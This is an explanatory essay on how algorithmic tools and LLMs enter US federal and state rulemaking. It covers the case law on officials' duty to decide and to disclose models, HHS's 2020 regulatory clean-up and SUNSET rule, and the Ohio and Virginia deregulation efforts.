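# Who decides when algorithmic tools prepare government regulations

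## How a regulation is made and where a tool can enter

A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under a power the legislature has given it. Federal regulations in the United States specify, for example, how often a pipeline operator must inspect its pipes and what crash protection a new car must have. Congress usually writes the statute in broad terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details through rulemaking, the procedure for issuing, changing or repealing a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure and the grounds on which a court may strike down a rule.

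Software plays a growing part in this work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defines an algorithmic tool in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) as a computer process that uses rules or inferences from data to turn inputs into outputs, in order to make or support decisions. This broad definition covers both a program that scans old rules for obsolete cross-references and a large language model (LLM), a system such as Gemini or ChatGPT that learns from text and generates it. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, describes two recent plans for such systems. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting and deregulation initiative that began in January 2025, hoped to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations, and the Department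 of Transportation planned to have Gemini draft new ones. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, is a critic of both plans.

Agencies that adopt these tools generally say that officials still make the final decision. Whether that is true depends on what the officials actually do, and the law is less specific about this than one might expect.

### From a subject to a final rule

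Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, recounts the history of a federal rule on crash protection in cars, which by then had gone through about 60 rulemaking notices. Its 1977 version would have required new cars to have "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. The 1981 attempt to repeal it went through most of the ordinary steps.

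The first step in making a regulation is choosing its subject. Congress may do this by statute, a new administration may bring its own programme, or career staff may notice that an old rule no longer works. In February 1981 the Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the restraint rule because of the car industry's economic troubles. At this stage, a tool can search all of an agency's rules and return candidates for revision or repeal. Ascher lists this use first in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*.

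Engineers, economists and lawyers on the agency's staff then gather evidence and set out options. For the restraint rule, they had surveys of drivers whose cars already had automatic belts and an estimate that compliance would cost about $1 billion. Staff can use machine learning at this stage to look for patterns in large data sets, so a tool may influence the substance of a rule well before anyone drafts it.

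Staff write up the result as a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM), the published document that proposes a rule and opens it to comment. Its preamble explains the agency's reasons. The agency's lawyers check its legal authority for the rule, and the agency head or a delegated official signs the notice. An LLM can write both the rule and the preamble.

Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House before publishing them. OIRA staff circulate the draft to other departments, question its cost and benefit estimates, and may ask for changes. OIRA reviews the final version too. A tool could compare the draft with other agencies' rules, or summarise a long economic analysis for the OIRA official who handles it.

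The comment period starts when the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Anyone may comment, and Ascher notes that some rules receive hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments. Agency staff sort and read them. Software can remove duplicates, group the rest by topic and summarise each group.

Agency staff then draft answers to the significant comments, which an LLM can also do. The head of the agency decides whether to issue the rule, change it or drop it. The preamble of the final rule contains the reasons and the answers, often over hundreds of pages. In the restraint case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety agency inside the Transportation Department, proposed repeal in April 1981, took written comments, held public hearings and then rescinded the requirement.

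Opponents can challenge a rule in court, as the insurer State Farm did. Judges review the rule on the administrative record, the materials the agency had before it when it decided. Government lawyers defend the rule and may well use software to search that record, but they cannot add reasons the agency never gave.

Under the APA, an agency may issue a rule without prior notice and comment if it has "good cause", for instance when comment is unnecessary because the change is routine and of no consequence to the public. Many agencies then use a direct final rule (DFR). As the Administrative Conference of the United States describes it, the agency publishes the final text and asks for comments at the same time, and the rule takes effect only if the agency receives no significant adverse comment.

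### What counts as an official's decision

The leading cases concern livestock. In 1930 the Department of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that commission firms charged at the Kansas City stockyards, and in June 1933 the Secretary signed an order that set maximum rates. The firms brought fifty suits, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence or read their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the order. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear" and held that the firms were entitled to prove their allegations and, if they did, to have the order set aside.

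Hughes allowed examiners to take evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it. But the deciding officer "must consider and appraise the evidence", and the Court objected to an arrangement in which one man knew the case and another was responsible for the order. If the Assistant Secretary had both heard the case and made the order, the Court would have faced only a question of delegation, which it left open. The agency also could not meet the requirement just by stating in the order that it had given the record "careful consideration". Hughes reasoned that if such a statement were enough, mere assertion would defeat the statute.

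Courts have read this as permitting considerable delegation. In *Southern Garment Mfrs. Ass'n v. Fleming*, the judges relied on Hughes's words about subordinates to support letting one preside at a hearing in the Administrator's place. A federal appeals court found a limit in 1974. Members of the National Labor Relations Board had given staff assistants general authority to vote for them on whether to review a regional director's decision. The assistants voted unanimously against review, nothing showed that the members normally looked at such votes, and the court refused to enforce the Board's decision.

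The stockyard case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, this time with the Secretary's candid testimony about how he had used the material prepared for him. The record ran to about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary dipped into it now and then, took the briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and held several conferences with officials. The Bureau of Animal Industry, the branch of his department that had conducted the case against the firms, wrote 180 findings. He changed a few of the rates and signed the order. When counsel asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said that it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's men.

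The Court accepted this as enough consideration by the Secretary. It assumed that he had understood the evidence and declined to "probe the mental processes of the Secretary". It still struck the order down, because the firms had not seen the findings, or any other definite statement of the government's case, until the order reached them, and so had had no chance to answer. Three years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter upheld a new order and added that the Secretary should never have had to testify about his reasoning, just as a litigant may not cross-examine a judge about a judgment.

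The two rules are in tension, because an official must consider the matter but a challenger can hardly ever ask whether the official did. Courts reconcile them through the presumption of regularity, under which they assume that officials did their duty unless clear evidence suggests otherwise. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has allowed officials to be questioned after a strong showing of bad faith, which is hard to make from outside an agency.

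It is also uncertain how broadly Morgan applies. Hughes relied on a statute that required a "full hearing", and he likened the Secretary's duty to a judge's. Most regulations require only notice, an opportunity to comment and a statement of reasons. Ascher argues that an agency's other duties, such as considering the relevant factors and answering comments, have a similar effect, so that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads an LLM's output and signs it. He calls the argument reasonable but untested.

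Even as an analogy, Morgan suggests why a tool differs from an assistant. The Bureau's officials had worked through the record, and the Secretary could question them about it. If an LLM summarises a 10,000-page record, the agency may have no one who has read it.

Since judges will not normally ask how an official reasoned, they read what the agency wrote. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the agency must have examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts and the choice. A rule normally fails, White wrote in *State Farm*, in any of these cases:

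- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence.
- The result is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's. They apply the same test to a repeal as to a new rule, which matters now that agencies use tools to find rules to repeal.

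NHTSA's repeal failed this test. The agency had learned that manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and that owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently, so the rule might save few lives. White acknowledged that this might justify banning the detachable belts, but it did not discredit airbags, which the agency still thought effective. "Not one sentence" of the agency's statement discussed requiring airbags alone. The manufacturers' lawyers later offered reasons against an airbag rule, but White refused to consider them because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency itself gave.

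The test measures the quality of a document better than the thinking of the official who signed it. An official who barely thought about a rule may still win in court if the preamble is well argued, and a carefully considered rule may be struck down because it was explained badly. This weakness is more serious now than it was in 1983 because an LLM can produce fluent reasons on request.

In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. It overruled the 1984 doctrine under which they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts still review an agency's policy choices and findings of fact deferentially, and must still check that the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making.

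### Four ways to frame a decision

Suppose a federal housing department has 3,000 sections of rules, and one of them, from 1994, requires owners of subsidised apartment blocks to test their boilers every October and file the result on a paper form. Even if a deputy secretary makes every formal decision about the boiler rule, a tool can influence what happens to it.

The tool can select what she looks at. She asks for outdated rules, and it returns 140 sections, including the boiler rule because it names a form that no longer exists. She reads all 140 carefully. She may notice if the tool has wrongly included a rule, but she can't notice if it has missed an outdated one, because she never sees the other 2,860 sections.

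Ranking and grouping affect material that she could read in full but will not. Her proposal to repeal the boiler rule draws 9,000 comments, which the tool sorts into twelve topics, largest first, and summarizes in a paragraph each. One letter comes from a heating engineer who found carbon monoxide leaks during the October tests. Because its wording resembles a tenants' form letter that arrived in 4,000 copies, the tool puts it in the group "general support for the rule", and that group's paragraph does not mention carbon monoxide.

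A default recommendation is the outcome that follows if the reviewing official does nothing or agrees. The deputy secretary's spreadsheet shows "repeal" beside the boiler rule. She can agree by doing nothing, but must write a justification by Friday if she disagrees, so inertia favours repeal. Similarly, White pointed out in *State Farm* that inertia favours the use of automatic seat belts, because a belt that someone has reattached keeps working until someone disconnects it again.

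The tool can also supply the text and the reasons. Suppose an LLM drafts a preamble stating that state building codes already require boiler tests. The draft reads well, and the deputy secretary corrects a date and signs it. But eleven states may have no such requirement. It may also have been more sensible to keep the test and abolish the paper form. That alternative is as obvious as the airbags-only rule that NHTSA overlooked, but the draft omits it, so the deputy secretary would have to think of it herself.

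Human staff do all of this too. The men in the Bureau of Animal Industry chose the evidence that mattered, arranged it, proposed the rates and wrote the reasons. So framing alone cannot turn a decision into a ratification. More seems to depend on whether the official can see what the tool left out, how long she has for each item, how hard it is for her to disagree, and whether anyone can tell her why the tool gave its answer. The Administrative Conference of the United States, writing about enforcement, advised agencies to consider whether their tools would "[d]evolve decisional authority to automated systems", which could happen with the boiler rule without anyone deciding that it should.

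### Two claims to test

The case for using these tools in rulemaking rests partly on the claim that the official's review is a real decision, meaning that she knows enough to refuse a recommendation and would refuse a bad one. This is hard to check. If she accepts 138 of the 140 proposed repeals, the tool may be very good or she may not be checking the recommendations, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, is one reason not to assume that the tool is good.

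Public comment is the other claimed safeguard against what the official misses. It nearly worked with the boiler rule, because the engineer wrote in to warn about carbon monoxide. But outsiders can correct a proposal only if they can comment before the rule takes effect, and with a direct final rule, somebody has to notice the text in the Federal Register and object in time. They may also need to know how the tool works to find its mistakes. Someone at the agency then has to read their comments. If the department sorts comments by machine, the engineer's warning has to get through the sorting before any official can act on it.

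## Computer models in rulemaking and the courts' conditions

Agencies used computer models to set standards decades before LLMs existed. These models predict how much pollution a limit will prevent, what it will cost an industry, or how many crashes a longer working day will cause. Officials then use the predictions to set the numbers in a rule. A modeller's assumption can therefore shape a standard even if the official who signs it has never heard of the assumption.

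Many disputes over agencies' computer models went to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The court required agencies to explain their models, defend them against criticism, and disclose the method and data while the public could still comment.

### Lead in gasoline

In October 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited all refiners to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. Lead was a cheap way to raise octane. Small refiners, many of which lacked the equipment to do without it, had faced looser limits until then. EPA concluded that most of them could comply by July 1983, relying on a Department of Energy model that EPA's contractor, Sobotka & Co., had run.

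The model merged all small refineries into one imaginary refinery with average costs, output and equipment, so a modern plant's spare capacity made up for an old plant's shortcomings. Real refineries have to buy the high-octane ingredients they can't make, but the model in effect assumed that refineries could trade any amount with each other at no cost. Sobotka acknowledged that this understated the cost of the limit.

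Thirteen small refiners sued the EPA. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), Judge Patricia Wald of the D.C. Circuit wrote that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and method, and must give a "complete analytic defense" if someone challenges the method. The court would also look for signs that the agency knew the model's limits. The agency could otherwise choose how simple a model to use, as long as the simplification didn't make its conclusions unreasonable.

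The refiners had not challenged the method in their comments, although EPA had put it in the record early, so Wald refused to hear technical objections. She still required EPA to justify the averaging because the agency's conclusion depended on it.

EPA did so. Refiners already bought and sold blending ingredients, and 17 small refineries probably couldn't have made saleable gasoline without them, even at three or four grams of lead. EPA had also created lead credits, which a refiner below the limit could sell to one above it, and had seen similar markets develop under other programmes. The court upheld the 1.10-gram limit.

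But the court rejected the assumption about trading for an interim limit of 1.90 grams, which EPA imposed on small refiners with two days' notice. EPA reasoned that these refiners already averaged 2.17 grams and could cover the difference with credits. Wald found nothing in the record to suggest that a credit market would form immediately. The average was also misleading, since the refiners' survey showed that 40 of 64 small processing refineries used 2.50 grams or more. The court vacated the interim limit for this reason and because EPA had never warned anyone that it might impose one.

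EPA also disclosed some of its evidence late. It placed several Sobotka studies in the public file on the last two days of the comment period and others nearly three weeks later, two days before it issued the rule. Wald called this "highly improper" but let the final limit stand, because the Department of Energy had submitted much the same information in comments on time and the refiners had been able to criticise the averaging. A challenger therefore has to show that losing the chance to comment mattered, which is easier for some hidden methods than for others.

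### The eleventh hour of driving

For about sixty years, long-haul truck drivers in the United States could drive for ten hours before they had to rest. In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) raised the limit to eleven. It also let drivers restart their weekly count of working hours after 34 consecutive hours off duty, which could add up to 17 hours to a week's work.

The D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in 2004 because the agency had ignored drivers' health. The judges also criticised its crash model, in which a driver had the same crash risk after ten hours of driving as after ten hours of rest. FMCSA kept both changes in its 2005 rule and revised the model to include "time on task", the tiring effect of driving itself.

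Judge Merrick Garland (2007), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, traced how the agency obtained its new figures:

1. A study for the agency used a database of more than 50,000 truck accidents from 1991 to 2002. For each hour of driving, it gave the share of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was fatigued. The share was under 1% in the first hour, 4.4% in the tenth, 9.6% in the eleventh and 25% for the thirteenth hour and everything after it.
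2. The agency replaced these figures with a smooth cubic curve. It had to put the 25% figure somewhere on the time axis, and it chose Hour 17.
3. It read each hour's risk off the curve and divided it by the average risk for the first eleven hours. This gave a "multiplier" for each hour of driving.
4. It ran simulated work schedules through the fatigue model, using these multipliers, and estimated the crashes under each version of the rule. It put a money value on the crashes avoided and compared this with the cost to the industry. An eleven-hour limit came out as more cost-effective than a ten-hour one.

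The choice of Hour 17 changes the result. A cubic curve can't pass through all thirteen points, so it can only approximate them. With the 25% figure at Hour 17, the curve can climb slowly and stay low at Hour 11. Moving the figure to Hour 13 makes the curve climb much sooner. Public Citizen, the consumer group that led the challenge, drew this alternative curve and got an eleventh-hour risk close to the study's 9.6%.

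In the original figures, the risk more than doubled between the tenth hour and the eleventh, but in the agency's multipliers it rose by only 30%. The curve alone must account for this difference, because dividing every hour's risk by the same average doesn't change the ratio between two hours. The division did make the eleventh-hour multiplier smaller, because the average included the risky eleventh hour.

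Nobody outside the agency could have pointed this out in time, because the agency published its proposal in January 2005 but revealed the new method only in August, with the final rule. During the comment period, the public record contained an earlier version of the crash study, which showed the hourly figures as a plain bar chart. A reader might well have thought that the chart favoured ten hours, and had no reason to comment on Hour 17.

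FMCSA's lawyers argued that the model was only an update and that the 2004 judgment had already alerted the public that time on task would be a factor. Garland answered that outsiders could foresee that the agency would account for time on task, but not how it would do so. The method was among the most critical material behind the rule, so withholding it violated the APA's notice-and-comment requirement.

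Public Citizen also had to show that it could have mounted a "credible challenge" if it had known the agency's method earlier. Its criticisms in court were enough, but it could make them only because the agency eventually published the method.

FMCSA may have had a good answer about Hour 17. After the oral argument, its counsel wrote to the court that crashes after the twelfth hour of driving had happened, on average, at about the seventeenth hour. Garland refused to consider this because neither the calculation nor its data was in the record. In a comment period, Public Citizen could have asked for the data and checked, for example, whether a few extremely long drives had raised the average. The agency had also tried a higher eleventh-hour risk in its model and still found an eleven-hour limit more cost-effective, although it didn't claim that this test covered both disputed steps. It is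 therefore unclear whether an open debate would have changed the rule.

The court vacated the eleven-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. Besides faulting the secrecy, Garland found that the agency had never explained how it handled Hour 17, why it divided by the average, or why its model left out the fatigue that builds up over a week of long hours. He took no position on whether the division was statistically sound. The drivers' association for which the case is named lost its own challenge to other parts of the rule.

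The dispute went on for years. According to the petitioners' brief from the law firm Gupta Wessler (2012), some of the same groups challenged the agency's next attempt, dropped that case, and returned to court over a December 2011 rule.

### The blacked-out radio tests

In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule for companies that send broadband internet over power lines, which can leak signals that interfere with nearby radios. The FCC concluded that the risk was low, based partly on five field studies by its own engineers. It released the studies only after it had issued the rule, and it blacked out some passages that it described as preliminary results or staff opinion.

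The national association of amateur radio operators sued the FCC. In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission*, Rogers, Tatel and Kavanaugh (2008) read the unredacted pages in private and found that the FCC had blacked out summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and analysis of the method. On one page, the FCC had left visible the heading "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines). Judge Judith Rogers held that an agency may not rely on a study while hiding the parts that explain its method or cast doubt on its data.

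The court sent the rule back without striking it down. It ordered the FCC to put the complete studies in the record and take comments on them. The FCC also had to justify or replace its assumption that the signal weakens by 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. Three British studies, which the FCC had dismissed in a sentence, suggested that 20 decibels might be more appropriate. A 40-decibel drop reduces field strength a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for 20 decibels, so the figure greatly affects how far interference is predicted to reach.

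After the FCC released the pages, the association, ARRL, quoted one of the withheld conclusions. The engineers had found "virtually no decay" in the emissions 230 metres along the line from the device that feeds in the signal. This finding doesn't establish how fast a signal weakens away from the line, but the amateurs would certainly have wanted to comment on it.

The judges also described what an agency may withhold. Rogers distinguished the engineers' studies from the staff analysis in an earlier case, which amounted to "cogitations upon the evidence" when the evidence itself was already public. Judge David Tatel added that an agency can keep a staff study out of the record by not relying on it.

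Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted the disclosure order only because earlier decisions bound him. He wrote that the APA's text does not require agencies to hand over studies. In 1978 the Supreme Court had told judges not to add procedures of their own. Rogers replied that her court was not adding any, because comment is worthless if the agency shows people only the evidence it likes. If the Supreme Court adopted Kavanaugh's view, agencies would still have to explain their models, since that duty comes from arbitrary-and-capricious review. But people outside the agency might not see the method until it was too late to comment.

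### What an agency could disclose about a language model

None of these opinions concerns an LLM, and how well they apply to one depends on what it does. Suppose the housing department with 3,000 sections of rules asks an LLM to score each section for obsolescence, and cites the scores when it proposes to repeal 140 of them. The scores play the same role as FMCSA's multipliers, and Garland's reasoning suggests that the department must reveal how it got them. If a staff member only asks the LLM to summarise studies that are already public, the department could call the summary "cogitations upon the evidence".

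The department could also easily avoid disclosure by using the scores to find the boiler rule and then defending the repeal on other grounds. On Tatel's account, it would not be relying on the scores, so it might never have to publish them, even though the scores would have determined which rules the deputy secretary looked at.

A department that uses an LLM would have trouble matching what FMCSA eventually published, even if it wanted to disclose everything. Public Citizen could find the questionable step in FMCSA's model, move one point from Hour 17 to Hour 13 and redraw the curve. An LLM produces its answer from billions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a choice like Hour 17. Many companies keep these numbers secret, but publishing them would not help a commenter much, because even specialists can seldom work out from them why the LLM gave the boiler rule a high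 score. If the department asks the LLM to explain the score, it gets more generated text, which may contain a good argument for repeal without describing how the LLM produced the score.

The department can, however, publish the prompt, the documents it supplied, the exact version and settings of the LLM, and all 3,000 scores, including those of the 2,860 sections it left alone. Outsiders with access to the same LLM could then delete the reference to the discontinued paper form from the boiler rule and run the prompt again. If the score drops sharply, the form probably affected it more than the boilers did. This is roughly like moving the point on FMCSA's curve, though it only shows what happened with one rule. The LLM may also give a different score on a second run, and its maker may withdraw that version before the comment period ends.

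A tool's error rate may be more useful than an explanation of how it works. Staff could review 200 sections by hand without seeing the tool's scores, and the department could publish how often the tool had missed an outdated rule or flagged a useful one. Wald looked for evidence that an agency understood the limits of its model, and this test would provide some. A model can be wrong even when its equations are fully public, as the refiners argued about the imaginary average refinery.

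One reply is that human staff work is just as opaque, because no one can reproduce the thinking of the analyst who chose Hour 17. Since the stockyard cases, judges have mostly reviewed the reasons an agency finally gives. On this view, a repeal with sound reasons should survive regardless of who or what drafted them.

This argument is persuasive when people can check the stated reasons without knowing where they came from. If an agency writes in the preamble that state codes already require boiler tests, a commenter can look up the codes. The argument is less persuasive when the tool has assessed a large body of evidence or left something out, because the finished text may give readers nothing to check.

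When asked, FMCSA's counsel explained Hour 17, presumably because someone at the agency knew how the figure was produced. An official asked about an LLM's score can also offer a reason, but may have no way of knowing whether that reason affected the score. The bar on reasons that lawyers offer after a rule is published would not prevent this, because an LLM can write its reasons before publication, and they count as the agency's own once an official signs the preamble.

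## The health department's 2020 clean-up of old rules, and state reviews in Ohio and Virginia

Agencies rarely review their existing rules. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required them to re-examine, within ten years, any rule that significantly affects many small businesses, and every president since Jimmy Carter has ordered some kind of retrospective review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has about 18,000 regulations, on subjects from food labels to hospital payments. In *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2021), HHS acknowledged that it planned 83 reviews in 2012 and had finished 33 by the end of August 2013. It also quoted a law professor's explanation that hardly anyone complains when a rule goes unreviewed, and that staff have little reason to look for evidence that their own agency's work is unnecessary.

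The work is also tedious, since a reviewer may read hundreds of pages to find one dead reference. HHS and the state of Ohio both tried to automate this part before ChatGPT existed.

### What the tool found at HHS

In 2019 HHS tried a text-analysis tool on its part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules in force. Until then its experts had mostly reviewed rules by hand, and each knew only some of the rules. The tool searched the text for "candidate" provisions that might be out of date, and specialists in the relevant divisions looked at what it found. HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020) describes the tool as "designed to accelerate and augment expert review". The department reported the incorrect citations "in conjunction with, and following validation by," these specialists.

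The tool found nearly 300 citations to sections that no longer existed, and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. The Regulatory Clean-Up rule, which HHS published on 16 November 2020, addressed only some of these problems. By HHS's count, it corrected nearly 100 citations, along with some erroneous language and spelling mistakes (Bloomberg Law, *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies*, 2020). Two months later, HHS was still describing the triplicate paperwork as a problem.

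Most of the corrections are routine. A rule about polysorbate 80, an additive used in making cottage cheese, still referred to a standard for lowfat cottage cheese that the Food and Drug Administration had revoked in 1996. Several health-grant rules relied on poverty guidelines from the Community Services Administration, at a citation that no longer exists, so HHS substituted its own guidelines. A 2010 Medicare rule cited section 495.220, which never existed, and HHS changed the number to 495.204.

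HHS issued the rule without inviting comments, using the good-cause exception on the ground that the changes had no substantive effect. The White House budget office did not review the rule, for much the same reason. The specialists' check was therefore the main safeguard before publication, but it was not perfect. In December HHS had to publish *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative; Correction* (2020), which fixed several errors, including a wrong section number in the explanation of a correction to another section number.

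A misprint like that does little harm, but one of the grammatical corrections may have changed a rule's meaning. The rule concerns the ombudsman programmes that states run for residents of nursing homes and other long-term care. The old text said that a state agency may not contract out the programme "if the other entity, and may not operate the Office directly if it", apparently leading into a list of disqualifying conflicts of interest. HHS removed the clumsy phrase "if the other entity" as a typo, but it seems to have limited the ban to contractors with such a conflict. Without it, the sentence can be read as a ban on all contracts, even though the previous sentence requires the state to contract the programme out if the state can't resolve a conflict of its own.

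A state official or an ombudsman might have pointed this out during a comment period. HHS did not say whether the tool or a person noticed the phrase. It also did not say in the rule how many candidates the tool produced or how many the specialists rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists' judgment changed the result. The Administrative Conference of the United States later commissioned a study of such projects, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023).

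### From broken citations to expiry dates

Twelve days before the Clean-Up rule, HHS had proposed something far more ambitious in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2020), known as the SUNSET rule. It published the final version on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden became president. Subject to some exceptions, every HHS regulation would expire unless the department assessed it in time. The deadline was the latest of these dates:

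- the end of the fifth calendar year after the year in which the SUNSET rule took effect
- the end of the tenth calendar year after the year in which HHS issued the regulation
- the end of the tenth calendar year after the year in which HHS last assessed it

In an assessment, staff would ask whether the regulation significantly affected many small businesses or other small bodies. If it did, they would have to do a full review. If they did nothing, the regulation would lapse.

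HHS used the 2019 machine analysis to help justify this. It pointed to the broken citations, the triplicate forms and the finding that 85% of the department's regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. It inferred that people doing a complete review "would find large numbers of requirements that would benefit from review" and perhaps from amendment or repeal.

The figures don't support that very well. Even if the 300 broken citations were all in different regulations, they would affect fewer than 2% of the 18,000. The 85% figure only measures whether anyone has changed the text. A rule may have stayed the same since 1985 because everybody forgot about it, or because it works. An official may even have reviewed it and decided to leave it alone, which a tool couldn't detect from the text.

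HHS also had evidence from a study of 61 federal rules, which compared the forecast ratio of benefits to costs with later estimates and found that the forecast had been about right for only 16 of them. But the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, and HHS admitted that samples of this kind were not necessarily representative. Such studies are a reason to review old rules, but they can't show which ones HHS should repeal, or that letting rules expire is a safe way to make officials review them.

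Every speaker at the public hearing had concerns about the proposal, opposed it or asked HHS to withdraw it, according to a passage that the law firm Crowell & Moring quoted in *HHS Finalizes SUNSET Rule, Placing Thousands of Regulations at Risk of Invalidation*. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) objected to the "lack of content-based prioritization of rules for review". The machine analysis was weak in this respect, because it gave a rule's age and its faulty references but not how much depended on the rule. When people at the hearing compared the plan to using a missile to kill a mouse, HHS replied that the problem was "not a mere mouse". It wanted a broad review rather than one limited to the handful of rules that somebody happened to complain about.

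The American Hospital Association also complained that the public had no adequate way to comment on the substance of the regulations under review, Healthcare Dive reported. The final rule required HHS to announce each month which assessments it was conducting, and people could comment on those regulations. A rule could still lapse without anyone deciding that it should, although HHS said that career civil servants would generally do the reviews and that the reviews would have to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review in court.

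Opponents sued on 9 March 2021. HHS, by then under the new administration, postponed the SUNSET rule before it could take effect. In the notice of postponement, it conceded that the court might find merit in some of the claims, and it corrected errors in the rule (HHS, 2021). In October it proposed to withdraw the rule because, according to Citeline's *SUNSET Goes Dark*, the reviews would consume too much of the department's resources and might harm public health. In its comment on that proposal, the American Action Forum, a policy group, cited the 85% and the 300 broken citations as evidence that HHS had neglected its duty to review. HHS delayed the effective date again in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely; Administrative Delay of Effective Date* (2022) and completed the withdrawal on 27 May (HHS, 2022), so the rule never took effect.

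### Ohio's word count

Ohio began its own project in early 2020 under the Common Sense Initiative, the state's office for cutting red tape, which Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted oversaw. The Galion Inquirer, a local newspaper, put the budget at up to $1.2 million. The public broadcaster WOSU (2020) reported at the start that a program would sort the text of the state's laws and regulations, and staff would then decide what was redundant or outdated.

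The tool was RegExplorer, made by the consulting firm Deloitte. Husted's team uploaded the regulations and used it to look for outdated and duplicate sections, as Axios reported in *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). The targets included references to telegraphs and cassette tapes, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024).

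Husted's office credited the project with removing 2.2 million words by the end of 2023, about an eighth of a regulatory code of 17.4 million. The larger figure sometimes cited, 5 million words, has always been a forecast. The governor's office announced it as a plan in *Governor DeWine, Lt. Governor Husted Announce Plan to Cut One-Third of Ohio* (2023), and in March 2025 the Office of Senator Jon Husted (2025) still described the state as "on the road" to it. All these numbers come from the officials who ran the project, and none is an independent count. They also don't show how many words the tool helped remove.

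A 2022 state law, rather than RegExplorer, set the size of Ohio's cut. It required agencies to reduce their regulations by 30% within three years, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted in *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024). An official who rejected one of RegExplorer's suggestions would still have had to meet that quota.

Husted told Axios that "no human being could make sense of the administrative code", but later wrote that reading the whole code would take 21 weeks (Husted 2025). At that rate, one person could read a random tenth of it in a little over two weeks, which would be enough to check RegExplorer's error rate by hand.

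### Virginia's requirement count

In 2022, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, set his agencies a target of cutting at least 25% of the requirements in their regulations. In July 2025 he ordered a review of the state's regulations with "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps with little supervision. His office announced the order in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2025). StateScoop reported that the tool would scan regulations and guidance documents, flag conflicts with statutes, identify redundancies and suggest new wording. According to Government Technology, the state also hoped it would help agencies that were still short of 25%. Under the order, starting in 2026, agencies had to use AI, with human involvement, in the reviews they conduct every four years.

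The tool could only suggest changes to regulations, and agencies decided which to pursue. State law requires agencies to give public notice and take comments before they amend a rule. The Office of Regulatory Management, a staff of four under the governor, ran the programme and counted the cuts.

In its *End of Administration Report* (2026), the office claimed to have "streamlined" 119,784 of the state's original 335,511 requirements, or 35.70%. It counted a requirement each time a rule said that someone "shall" or "must" do something, or must not. Some of the streamlined requirements are still in force, because agencies got partial credit for making a requirement less strict. When the cosmetology board cut the training it demands from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it earned credit for a third of each requirement involved.

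Virginia's housing department began with 161,262 requirements, almost half the state's total, and considered 98.5% of them critical to health, safety and welfare, so it looked for a different measure. It calculated that its amendments to the residential code saved $24,102 on a reference house, and divided this by $93,870, an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of a new home. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management accepted the result, 25.7%, as a reduction in stringency. In the final figures, the department has 48,237 fewer requirements, about two fifths of the statewide cut. Most of that reduction appears to come from converting the saving on the house into a number of requirements, since the department had considered only about 2,400 of its original requirements non-critical.

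Agencies also removed more than 57,000 requirements by dropping long technical documents that their rules had incorporated by reference. Many of these documents were no longer enforced, so dropping them may well be sensible, but it relieves people of less than the number suggests.

It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Route Fifty reported in *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) that agencies had already reached 26.8% by the time of the order. About nine percentage points would then have come afterwards, with or without the tool. But the order's date does not reliably separate the work done before the AI pilot from the work done after it began. The regulatory office wrote in one place that the order launched the pilot, and in another that the governor issued the order because the pilot had gone so well.

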